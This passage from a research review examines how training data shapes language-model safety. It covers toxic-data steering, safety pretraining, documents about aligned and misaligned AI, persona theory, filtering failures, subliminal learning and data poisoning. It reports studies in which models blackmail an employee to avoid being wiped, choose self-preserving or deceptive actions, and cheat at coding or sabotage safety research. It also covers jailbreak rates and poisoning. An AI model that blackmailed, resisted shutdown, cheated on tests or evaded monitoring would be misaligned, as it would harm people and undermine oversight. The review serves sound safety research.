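| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

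The 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model without intervention, but less toxic under every intervention. Medium and strong steering also damaged the 4chan model more, so a fair comparison should match the models by loss. Loss was similar for the 4chan model with medium steering and the clean model with strong steering. In that comparison, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.28 against 13.33). The case for adding 4chan data is stronger with weak steering, because the weakly steered 4chan model was less toxic on both sets than the clean model with medium steering, and was damaged less.

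Ordinary post-training produced a similar pattern. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, the ToxiGen score was 38.86 for the clean model and 27.45 for the model with 10% 4chan text. After training on example conversations alone, the difference was less than 2 points. The evidence is weaker for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. With strong steering, attacks succeeded on 46% of 200 prompts against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model, but this difference could be due to chance.

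Li and colleagues think toxic text helps because it gives the model a clearer internal representation of toxicity. They trained a probe on each of the model's attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier words. On average, the probes were about 1 percentage point more accurate in a model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean model. This difference is small, but the 4chan model had more heads whose probes were very accurate, which matters because steering changes only 30 heads.

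The proposed mechanism starts from the idea that a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features have to overlap. The researchers measure the overlap for feature *i* as

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where *v<sub>i</sub>* is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1. A value of 0 means the direction is at right angles to all the others, and a value of 1 means it lies along the same line as another one. Suppose the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for informal language. Pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity then also pushes them 0.8 units away from informality, and the model starts to sound stiff. In a tiny model with 12 patterns to represent in four dimensions, a rare group of patterns overlapped with the others more than average, and the overlap fell as the researchers added examples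 of that group.

This explains why steering might work better on a model trained on more toxic text, but not why it worked best at about 10%. Above that share, the models kept getting better at detecting toxicity, but steering became less effective. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right share by experiment. Their starting corpus was unusually clean, whereas ordinary web text already contains some toxic text, so the result is a better argument against removing all of it than for adding more.

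### Rewriting harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) kept much of the information in harmful web pages but presented it to the model differently. They scored each page for harmfulness from 0 (safe) to 5, then had a language model rewrite the moderately harmful pages to explain the danger or the history, in formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures. For example, it turned a page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.

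For the worst pages, scored 4 or 5, the team generated dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and explains why. They also turned these dialogues into moral lessons written like educational web pages. They inserted a warning tag at random points in unsafe text so that the model learned to predict the tag near harmful material.

SafeBeam is a method of generating text that uses the tags. The model develops several partial answers at once. At each step, SafeBeam discards the half most likely to continue with the warning tag, then keeps the most probable of the rest. Like an output filter, it works only if whoever runs the model chooses to use it.

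The team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, gave them all the same safety training, and fine-tuned them on school mathematics. The table shows the attack success rate, which is the percentage of harmful requests a model complied with.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unmodified web text | 38.8 |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8 |
| Score-0 pages and rewritten pages | 33.6 |
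| The same, plus refusals | 25.1 |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0 |
| The same, plus warning tags | About 8 |

Before the mathematics fine-tuning, every model complied with almost none of the requests, so a test at that point would have missed the differences between them. Using the warning tags only in fine-tuning left the rate at about 30%, which suggests the model needs to learn them during pretraining.

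Training only on the safest pages made the model more likely to comply with dangerous requests than training on everything. Maini and colleagues attribute this to the model never having seen unsafe text and so not having learned how to respond to it. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) adds that a model can combine harmless material into unsafe behaviour even if its corpus contains nothing unsafe, and proposes inserting short reflections on safety throughout the text. However, a model trained only on safe pages might know too little to be much help with the dangerous requests it agrees to.

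The large improvement from the refusals is also less surprising because those dialogues covered many of the same kinds of request as the tests, such as hacking and fraud. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that rewriting toxic text before training made models much less toxic but slightly worse at writing. It also reports that stricter rewriting can remove sarcasm and emotional force, which a novelist using the model might miss.

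### When to introduce the safety data

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same rewritten pages, refusals and tags but added them at different points in training. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. One model received the interventions from the start. Two others trained on safe text alone for the first 20% or 60% of training, and a fourth did so throughout.

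Under ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four. The best time to start depended on how the model generated its answers, as the table shows.

| Test | Best start, ordinary sampling | Best start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After safety training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics fine-tuning | About 20% | 0% |
| Against optimised jailbreaks | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

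SafeBeam depends on the model knowing when the warning tag is likely to appear, which would explain why more practice with the tag helps. Probes support this explanation, since they separated safe from harmful text most cleanly when training used the tags from the start. For ordinary sampling, Sam and colleagues suggest that a model should learn language and general knowledge before it learns about safety, because otherwise it may pick up only shallow rules. They haven't tested this idea, and it doesn't explain why a late start also worked best against jailbreaks under SafeBeam.

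A later start also means less safety data. The model that started at 0% trained on the modified mixture for all 600 billion tokens, and the one that started at 60% for only 240 billion. More safety data was not always better, so quantity alone can't explain the results, but the experiment doesn't fully separate quantity from timing. The error bars come from repeated sampling of answers, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

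Models that received the interventions later did worse on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions. Accuracy was 12.7% when the interventions began at 0% of pretraining, 10.0% at 20%, and 5.8% at 60%. The model that never received them scored 6.0%. The rewritten pages probably contain facts that the safe pages lack, so a model may miss those facts if its developer starts too late or filters out harmful pages instead of rewriting them.

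Safety data can still have a lasting effect when added very late in pretraining. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares models whose last 500 million tokens of pretraining were either web text or safety text. In one comparison, the two versions refused harmful requests about equally often after fine-tuning on example conversations (89.5% for web text and 88.2% for safety text), but further training then eroded refusals far less in the safety-text version. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) likewise reports that models with safety data in mid-training stayed safe when later fine-tuning contained little of it. The benefit of adding safety data before fine-tuning may therefore appear only after further training on other data.

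### Why medicine differs from rudeness

Rathi and Radford found that removing medical text from pretraining data can make it easier to teach a model to refuse medical questions. They fine-tuned 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse everyday health questions while answering other requests normally. On new health questions, the model pretrained with medical tokens replaced by placeholders refused twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it still answered other requests. We would expect the opposite result if models needed to read toxic text to handle it well.

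The results depended on the filtering method. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the one trained on unfiltered data. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions, so it had hardly learned to tell the two apart.

Rathi and Radford suggest that token replacement helps because the model only has to detect words it was never trained on. A question about ibuprofen contains such a word, and the model can learn to refuse whenever one appears. But every word in an insult like "people like you ruin every party" is common in harmless text, so the model has to recognize what the words mean together, which it learns from text that uses them as an insult.

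The researchers' probes fit this explanation. Large models trained with medical text filtered out could separate medical from non-medical text almost as well as the unfiltered model, but they captured too little of the content to reliably tell neurology from infectious disease.

A failed refusal also matters less when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. If the filtered model answers a medical question anyway, the answer will probably be useless, whereas a model that fails to stay polite can still write an effective insult.

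But the test required the models to refuse all health questions, and a real assistant has to refuse some questions on a subject and answer others. A model that refuses whenever it sees an unfamiliar medical word would refuse a worried parent as well as a poisoner. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes safety training that includes harmless requests that look harmful, so that the model learns not to refuse them.

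## Do texts about AI change how a model behaves as an AI?

Web text includes a great deal of writing about AI, from film plots in which a computer turns on its crew to research papers on how AI systems might deceive their developers. Developers usually tell an assistant that it is an AI. If the model then predicts what an AI would do next, it may draw on how AIs are described in its training data, just as its predictions about nurses depend on what it has read about them. An AI is misaligned if it acts against the intentions of the people it is supposed to serve, for instance by deceiving them or resisting shutdown. Researchers worry that training on text that predicts such behaviour makes a model more likely to behave that way, an effect they call self-fulfilling misalignment.

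Finished assistants sometimes give answers that fit this idea. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". An AI that turns everything into paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI risk, and post-training is very unlikely to have encouraged this goal. But the opening words strongly suggested a sinister secret, so the answer is better evidence of where the model's ideas about AI come from than of a hidden goal.

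### Four models and 4,174 dilemmas

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested the hypothesis by comparing four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first model trained on the natural corpus. For the second, the researchers used a blocklist to remove text about AI or hostile non-human characters such as HAL 9000, which made up 9.3% of the pretraining data. The other two trained on the natural corpus plus synthetic articles, lecture transcripts, stories and other texts about AIs facing high-stakes decisions. These synthetic texts made up about 1% of the total. The AIs chose badly in one model's texts and well in the other's.

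The models were tested on 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote based on blog posts, podcasts and textbooks about AI safety. Each question offers two actions, one of which is misaligned and would help the AI protect itself or its goals. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values.

For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles, the researchers generated about 2,800 synthetic documents of each kind. They generated none for the 1,503 questions based on textbooks, so the textbook questions test whether the effect extends to new scenarios. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before and after all four models went through the same post-training. In both cases, the researchers told the model in the prompt that it was an AI.

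| Training data | Article questions, base | Article questions, post-trained | Textbook questions, base | Textbook questions, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural corpus | 45 | 41 | 40 | 39 |
| Text about AI removed | 31 | 31 | 22 | 26 |
| Misaligned AI added | 51 | 27 | 40 | 19 |
| Aligned AI added | 9 | 12 | 6 | 10 |

Adding documents about aligned AI had by far the largest effect, and it worked about as well on the textbook questions, so the model hadn't just memorised answers. Most of the benefit remained after post-training. When the prompt also described the assistant as helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with these documents made misaligned choices on 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on the natural corpus.

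### What the choices measure

Choosing at random between two options would give a score of 50%, so the natural-corpus model's 45% suggests that it had little preference either way. That model also had the strongest tendency to pick whichever option came first, which pulls its score towards 50% because the researchers averaged over both orders. Some of the gap between 45% and 31% could therefore come from how the models handled the question format rather than from the texts about AI in their training data.

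The textbook questions also covered much the same risks as the article questions, such as deception and seeking power. Tice and colleagues tried adding stories that were less like the tests, including public-domain novels rewritten to give characters such as Huckleberry Finn a loyal AI companion, but these worked much less well. The researchers suggest that the main documents may have succeeded mostly because they resembled the tests.

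Ordinary training can achieve similar scores. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which had much more training but none of these documents, made misaligned choices on 14% of the article questions under the same prompt. The documents brought a model with less training to 12%, but Tice and colleagues didn't test whether adding them would improve a model like Olmo 3.

The result of adding documents about misaligned AI is the hardest to reconcile with the hypothesis. Before post-training, the extra documents made the model slightly worse on the article questions and no different on the textbook ones. After post-training, the model did better than the natural-corpus model on both. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has seen more of it, much as models trained on some 4chan posts were easier to make polite.

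### Adding the documents late

That puzzle disappears when the documents come near the end of training. Tice and colleagues trained further versions with synthetic documents only in mid-training (roughly the last 10% of base-model training) or only in an extra billion tokens afterward. The table shows misaligned choices on the article questions.

| When the documents were added | Aligned AI, base | Aligned AI, post-trained | Misaligned AI, base | Misaligned AI, post-trained |
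|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 9 | 12 | 51 | 27 |
| Mid-training only | 6 | 20 | 67 | 47 |
| Extra billion tokens at the end | 1 | 14 | 74 | 48 |

The model that saw documents about misaligned AI late in pretraining still did worse after post-training than the natural-corpus model, which scored 41%. This is the study's best evidence that negative text about AI can do lasting harm.

Adding documents about aligned AI only in mid-training gave 73% of the improvement measured after post-training, and adding them at the very end gave 93%. Both versions used about 500 million tokens of synthetic text, a tenth as much as adding it throughout training. These results fit the general advantage of adding data late, but the exact ranking is less certain because the researchers trained each version only once.

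*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) found a much greater benefit from starting early. The researchers inserted short comments into about 10% of pretraining documents. The comments were written in the first person, as if by the assistant, and judged the text against a written set of values. The researchers trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, then tested them on moral dilemmas that the comments hadn't targeted. Including the comments from the start reduced risky choices by about 18 percentage points compared with ordinary training. Adding the same comments only at the end made the model more resistant to jailbreaks but did not reduce risky choices.

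The results may differ because Tice and colleagues' documents described situations close to the test, while the comments had to teach values that the model could apply elsewhere. Late training may be enough for the first but not the second. In a smaller experiment, starting early reduced risky choices by only 4 points more than starting late, compared with 19 points in the larger one. Both studies used models too small for realistic tests of an AI acting on its own.

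### A test with more reasoning training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a test of Tice and colleagues' documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The researchers trained one version on about 340 million tokens of documents about aligned AI, another on the same amount of text about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, without any safety training.

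The versions ranked as expected on Tice and colleagues' questions, but the gaps were smaller. On a broader set of conversations, the version trained on documents about aligned AI and the one trained on documents about misaligned AI mostly behaved alike, and both did at least as well as the version without extra documents. When the models had to carry out tasks, such as coding problems they could pass only by cheating, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

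OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment may make a model more sensitive to the subject, regardless of how the AIs in the documents behave. This would explain why both kinds of document helped in conversation. However, 340 million tokens may be too few, and other kinds of document might work better.

### Stories and a constitution for Claude

Anthropic had more success in tests where a model acts on its own. In one test, the model manages a company's email, learns that an employee plans to wipe the model, and finds evidence that the employee is having an affair. Some Claude 4 models threatened to reveal the affair unless the employee cancelled the plan.

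In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the models' safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, so in this unfamiliar situation the models relied on what pretraining had taught them about AIs. As evidence, they cited a related sabotage test in which Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

The researchers then trained base models further on synthetic documents discussing Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants Claude to have, and on synthetic stories about AIs behaving admirably. After a short stage of training on ordinary conversations to turn the models into assistants, the blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without the synthetic text, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail.

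About 12,000 of the stories, or 30 million tokens, showed AIs handling difficulties calmly, for example by setting boundaries in a tense conversation. Adding them to the other documents reduced blackmail and similar misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories described the AI's reasons as well as its actions, which may be why they generalised better than Tice and colleagues' fiction. A more capable model may also learn more from a story. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which features of the stories matter.

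Their experiments with example conversations also suggest that training works better when the examples include reasons. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios much like the tests, in which the assistant resisted temptation. This lowered the average rate of misconduct across three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant's answers also discussed its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and adding more of these examples lowered it to about 1%.

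A very different dataset of 3 million tokens worked equally well with one twenty-eighth as much text. It contained conversations in which users faced ethical dilemmas of their own and the assistant gave them careful advice. The model trained on it also did better on a broader alignment assessment, so it had probably learned something more general than how to pass the tests.

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the documents' effect would last by giving a smaller Claude model further training with rewards. The versions trained on documents about the constitution stayed ahead throughout. But this training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it reinforced what the documents taught, whereas OpenAI's training rewarded correct answers to mathematics and coding problems. The result therefore doesn't show that the effect would survive long training on unrelated skills.

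Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the misconduct tests. Anthropic improved other parts of its safety training at the same time, so the score doesn't show how much the documents contributed.

### What cream cheese can teach

Documents can also change what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each on documents about a different model specification, which is a developer's written description of how its model should behave. In one specification, the reason for a set of cheese preferences was valuing affordability, and in the other it was a fondness for American culture. The researchers then trained both copies on the same conversations, in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie.

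Afterwards, the first copy tended to prefer cheaper options in art, fashion and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The conversations were compatible with either value, and the documents determined which one each copy learned.

Li and colleagues next wrote a specification about self-preservation that explained why fear of being replaced can distort an AI's judgment. They trained two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on 41 million tokens of documents about the specification, then fine-tuned the models on simple conversations. The table shows how often the models took harmful actions when they faced replacement while working as email agents.

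| Training | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with written reasoning, no documents | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Models trained on the documents also needed 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning conversations to reach similar results. But with up to 80,000 conversations that included written reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents, so a developer who already does extensive safety training may gain less from them.

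Explaining the rules in a specification also helped. When the documents only stated rules, Qwen2.5 misinterpreted its own safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. More detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and explanations of the values behind the rules reduced it to 2%.

### When later examples disagree

In most of these experiments, the later training agreed with the documents or was largely unrelated to them. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a few later examples conflict with the documents. In the paper's invented world, an AI assigns crews to trading voyages and can either follow a charter that shares out the work fairly or choose the cheapest crew.

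The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about AIs that follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. But when 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) favoured the cheapest crew over the charter, that rate fell to 13%.

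The two versions of the model described and endorsed the charter about equally often in conversation, so a developer who only asked the model about its values would have missed the change.

The documents also only partly taught rules that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated. GLM followed these rules 53% of the time, up from 19% without the documents. Baines and colleagues used one invented setting for most of their tests and usually trained each version once. They also expect that leading developers have better methods than the public ones the study copied. The sensitivity to a few examples is still an important weakness, because real post-training data come from many sources and some could easily conflict with a developer's stated values.

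### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues offer one explanation for why text about AI affects an assistant. According to their persona selection model, pretraining teaches a language model to imitate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional villains and robots. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. A simple way to write the idea is

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_k p(k \mid x)\, p(a \mid k, x)$$

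Here *x* is the prompt, *a* is an action and *k* is a persona. The model's chance of taking an action depends on how likely each persona is given the prompt and how likely that persona is to take the action. Text about AI can make some personas more likely when the prompt mentions an AI, and it can change how those personas behave.

The account predicts that a model will learn more from an example than the behaviour it shows. Suppose a model gives a 95% probability to a careful Assistant and 5% to a malicious one, and that the careful one would write sabotaged code 1% of the time and the malicious one 60%. If an example shows the Assistant writing sabotaged code, the probability that it is malicious rises to

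$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.6}{0.05 \times 0.6 + 0.95 \times 0.01} \approx 0.76$$

If the user had asked for flawed code as an exercise, both personas might write it 90% of the time, and the probability would stay at 5%. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the theory, describes an experiment with a matching result. Training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research, but not when the training prompts explicitly asked it to cheat.

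The theory also predicts that a model can learn how to behave from statements about its character. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to act as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had not been trained on examples of Pangolin doing so.

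The success of Anthropic's stories also fits the theory. OpenAI's results fit less well, because under the theory, documents about misaligned AI should have made the model behave worse in conversation. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the theory explains. They also think longer post-training could give a model goals that don't belong to any persona.

One of their own experiments is hard to explain with the Assistant persona alone. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message about a coin flip, where heads meant a harmless probability question and tails meant a request to help poison a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The base model showed little preference in tests of this kind. The Assistant's preferences therefore seem to affect what the model writes even when it is completing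 someone else's words.

### Adding good examples or removing bad ones

In Tice and colleagues' base models, adding documents about aligned AI reduced misaligned choices on the article questions to 9%, while removing text about AI reduced them only to 31%. Doing both reduced them to 4%, but after post-training the rate was 11% with both and 12% with the added documents alone. Removing other text about AI therefore seems to add little once a model has been trained on documents about aligned AI.

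Tice and colleagues point out that their documents often show an AI considering a harmful action, rejecting it and explaining why. A model trained without text about AI has hardly any examples of an AI facing that choice. Similarly, models trained without toxic text are worse at recognising it.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to filtering, because the researchers wrote the added documents for the tested scenarios. Their blocklist also removed most neutral discussion of AI, so the experiment didn't test removing only the bad examples. Adding documents lowered average performance on seven general tests by 2 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for filtering.

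Developers may still want to filter some text about AI because of the knowledge it contains. Tice and colleagues cite detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model detect when it is being monitored. A story about an honest AI might make the model less likely to use that information, but it wouldn't stop the model from learning it.

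## Why can unwanted behaviour survive a clean-looking dataset?

Flattery is harder to filter out of a corpus than virology, because thousands of documents can each encourage it slightly without any of them looking bad.

Nearly all the experiments on this problem concern later training, usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example conversations. Researchers can change a small dataset and retrain a model many times, which is impractical with a pretraining corpus. The results may therefore not fully carry over to pretraining, but later training is still important for safety. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* attributes most safety-related traits of the Gemini models to pretraining combined with SFT, not to later training with rewards.

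### Dropping prompts and swapping answers

Developers often make example conversations by collecting prompts and having an existing model, the teacher, write the answers. A new model, the student, then trains on these conversations. If the student picks up a bad habit, deleting the conversations that show it often works surprisingly poorly, according to Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, an informal report from June 2026.

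The team studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash. The model expressed negative emotion when users kept telling it that it was wrong, doubted that the year was 2026 when summarising documents from that year, and attempted blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Olmo 3 had none of these traits after its own fine-tuning, though it was probably not capable enough to attempt blackmail.

The researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash several times on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, using answers from a different teacher model each time. Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but not when models from other developers had. Since the prompts were the same, the difference must have come from the answers. Negative emotion fell with the new prompts, whichever model wrote the answers.

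The team then looked for smaller groups of prompts that mattered most. For date confusion, these were 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, 540 where an answer involved role-play. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with the ones from Olmo's data removed the trait, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect.

The team had started with seven possible reasons why filtering fails. The table shows how each fared.

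| Possible reason | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Mild examples of the trait escape the filter and teach stronger forms | Fits the results |
| Unrelated text carries the trait between models with the same starting weights | Unlikely, because teacher and student started from different weights |
| The model learns that it is Gemini and imitates what it read about Gemini in pretraining | Simple versions unlikely, because the three traits behaved differently |
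| The remaining answers still suggest an assistant with the trait | Mild support |
| The prompts don't cover the test situation, so the model falls back on pretraining | Possible for negative emotion only |
| Some prompts cause the trait even with good answers | Possible for negative emotion only |
| Pretraining has fixed the trait, so no example conversations can change it | Ruled out for date confusion and blackmail |

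For date confusion and blackmail, the first and fourth reasons remain plausible, and the experiments can't separate them.

### How small hints add up

The fourth reason follows from the persona selection model. Suppose a model could become assistant *A*, which has the trait, or assistant *B*, which doesn't. If training worked like ideal statistical reasoning, the odds after *n* examples would be

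$$\frac{P(A \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(B \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i \mid A)}{p(x_i \mid B)}$$

Each fraction in the product is how many times more likely assistant *A* is than *B* to write example *x<sub>i</sub>*. Suppose the odds start at 1,000 to 1 against *A*. The dataset has 900 ordinary answers that *A* is 1% more likely than *B* to write, and 100 revealing ones that *A* is 10% more likely to write. Together they raise the odds to more than 100,000 to 1 in favour of *A*.

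If the developer deletes the 100 revealing answers, the other 900 still multiply the odds by about 7,700, so *A* is still more likely, at nearly 8 to 1. A reader who checked any of those 900 answers would find almost nothing wrong with it. If the developer instead replaces the 100 answers with ones that are 10% more likely to come from *B* than from *A*, the odds fall to about 1 to 1,800. They fall further because replacement adds evidence against the trait as well as removing evidence for it.

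Real training is messier than this, but lecture notes from MIT similarly predict that weak correlations across a fine-tuning dataset can add up to a change in behaviour, even if the examples have nothing to do with that behaviour. Replacing data also worked better than deleting it in an experiment on preference data. *Probe-based data attribution*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, examined an Olmo 2 model that had begun to comply with some harmful requests it used to refuse. Deleting the examples responsible reduced this compliance by 63%, and swapping their "better" and "worse" labels reduced it by 78%.

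### Habits that deletion doesn't remove

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on about 25,000 examples and tried to remove seven habits, such as presenting both sides of every question. They ranked the examples by how much each seemed to contribute to a habit, deleted the top 10% or 25%, and retrained the model. For every habit except refusing harmful requests, deleting these examples generally worked no better than deleting examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", but deleting the top 10% didn't make the model use such phrases any less.

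Training on coding problems alone also brought out most of the habits. Rosser and colleagues suspect that Olmo 3 had already learned to imitate various assistants by the end of mid-training, and that almost any fine-tuning brings out the imitation. Deletion worked somewhat better on a model that had skipped mid-training. If they are right, a developer who wants to change these habits has to start with the earlier data.

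The experiment used a scaled-down imitation of Olmo's fine-tuning, with about 1% of the data and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The resulting model gave usable answers only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the official version, so some of the measured differences may reflect generally poor answers.

The same ranking methods could work when the bad data was obvious. Rosser and colleagues mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. A model fine-tuned on the mixture gave misaligned answers to 18.72% of unrelated questions. The researchers then used each method to select 6,000 examples to delete.

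| Method | Risky advice deleted (%) | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0 | 18.72 |
| Random | 50.3 | 13.94 |
| Influence functions | 70.8 | 12.15 |
| Comparing activations | 67.6 | 6.14 |
| Probe | 76.4 | 2.65 |
| Language model as judge | 97.3 | 0.00 |

The judge did best because anyone who reads the risky advice can see what is wrong with it. Filtering examples one by one therefore seems to work when the flaw is visible in each example and the base model doesn't already have the behaviour.

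### Narrow training with broad effects

The misaligned answers in that test are a case of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning a model on code with security flaws. The model then misbehaved on tasks unrelated to code (*Re-Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). A filter that looks for cruelty or deception would probably let such code through.

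Training examples can cause unwanted behaviour without having a visible flaw. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites a later experiment that produced broad misalignment from individually innocuous biographical facts. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) also cites evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training.

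One explanation is that fine-tuning brings out a character the model learned in pretraining. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared the internal features of four open models before and after such fine-tuning. Features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm grew stronger, while those related to safety and to being an assistant grew weaker. When the researchers strengthened single features in well-behaved models, up to 62% of answers became misaligned.

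They then searched a million documents from an open pretraining corpus for text connected with these features, and found stories about villains and domination. This is some of the only evidence that connects emergent misalignment to pretraining data, but it doesn't show that deleting the stories would prevent the problem. A model that had never read about villains would also know little about fiction or history.

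The fine-tuned models also give many more misaligned answers to some questions than to others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could predict some of this variation from a model's activations on the test questions before the narrow fine-tuning.

### Traits in unrelated text

Subliminal learning is even harder to detect. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues had a teacher model with a trait, such as a favourite animal, write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on the numbers picked up the trait, even after the researchers had filtered the data. This probably happened because the two models started from the same weights, so an update that makes the student's numbers more like the teacher's also makes its other answers slightly more like the teacher's.

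Ordinary prose can carry a trait too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model that preferred dolphins paraphrased text, and strict checks confirmed the paraphrases were faithful. The student model's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text had nothing to do with dolphins, and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. The paper concludes that filtering by content isn't enough, but that developers could still test the model that wrote the data.

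Sometimes the student picks up a trait related to the teacher's instead of the same one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports this for favourite colours, so a test for the teacher's exact preference can miss the transfer. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student wrote all the text itself but still picked up a trait through the scores a judge model gave its answers.

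How much this matters in practice is unclear. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the original finding, but the effect's strength varied with the trait and task, and some models didn't show it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that the effect disappeared when fine-tuning changed all the weights, and depended on using similar prompts in training and testing. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that can find and block the transfer without harming the student's performance on its task.

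Pretraining corpora now include text by earlier models, but a new model that starts from random weights doesn't share a starting point with them. Subliminal learning is therefore probably a greater risk when a developer fine-tunes a model on text from a closely related model than during pretraining.

### Deliberate poisoning

Someone may also plant harmful examples on purpose, which researchers call data poisoning. Souly and colleagues (2025) found that a small, nearly constant number of poisoned documents can be enough to affect models of very different sizes, so a larger pretraining corpus doesn't necessarily reduce the risk. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed that fine-tuning data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (2026) that adding clean data can make poisoned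 data more harmful in small models. A developer who screens each dataset separately could therefore miss a problem that arises only when the datasets are combined.

### Judging data by its effect

A developer can judge a document by how it would change the model rather than by whether it looks harmful. Influence functions estimate this change directly, but in the test with risky financial advice they did little better than random deletion, while a language model that just read the examples did far better.

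Another option is to train a small model on the dataset and see how it behaves. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, offer some support for this in fine-tuning. They compared how often a model shows a trait in the subject it was fine-tuned on, *r*<sub>in</sub>, with how often it shows the trait elsewhere, *r*<sub>out</sub>. The two rates roughly follow

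$$\Phi^{-1}(r_{\text{out}}) = a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(r_{\text{in}})$$

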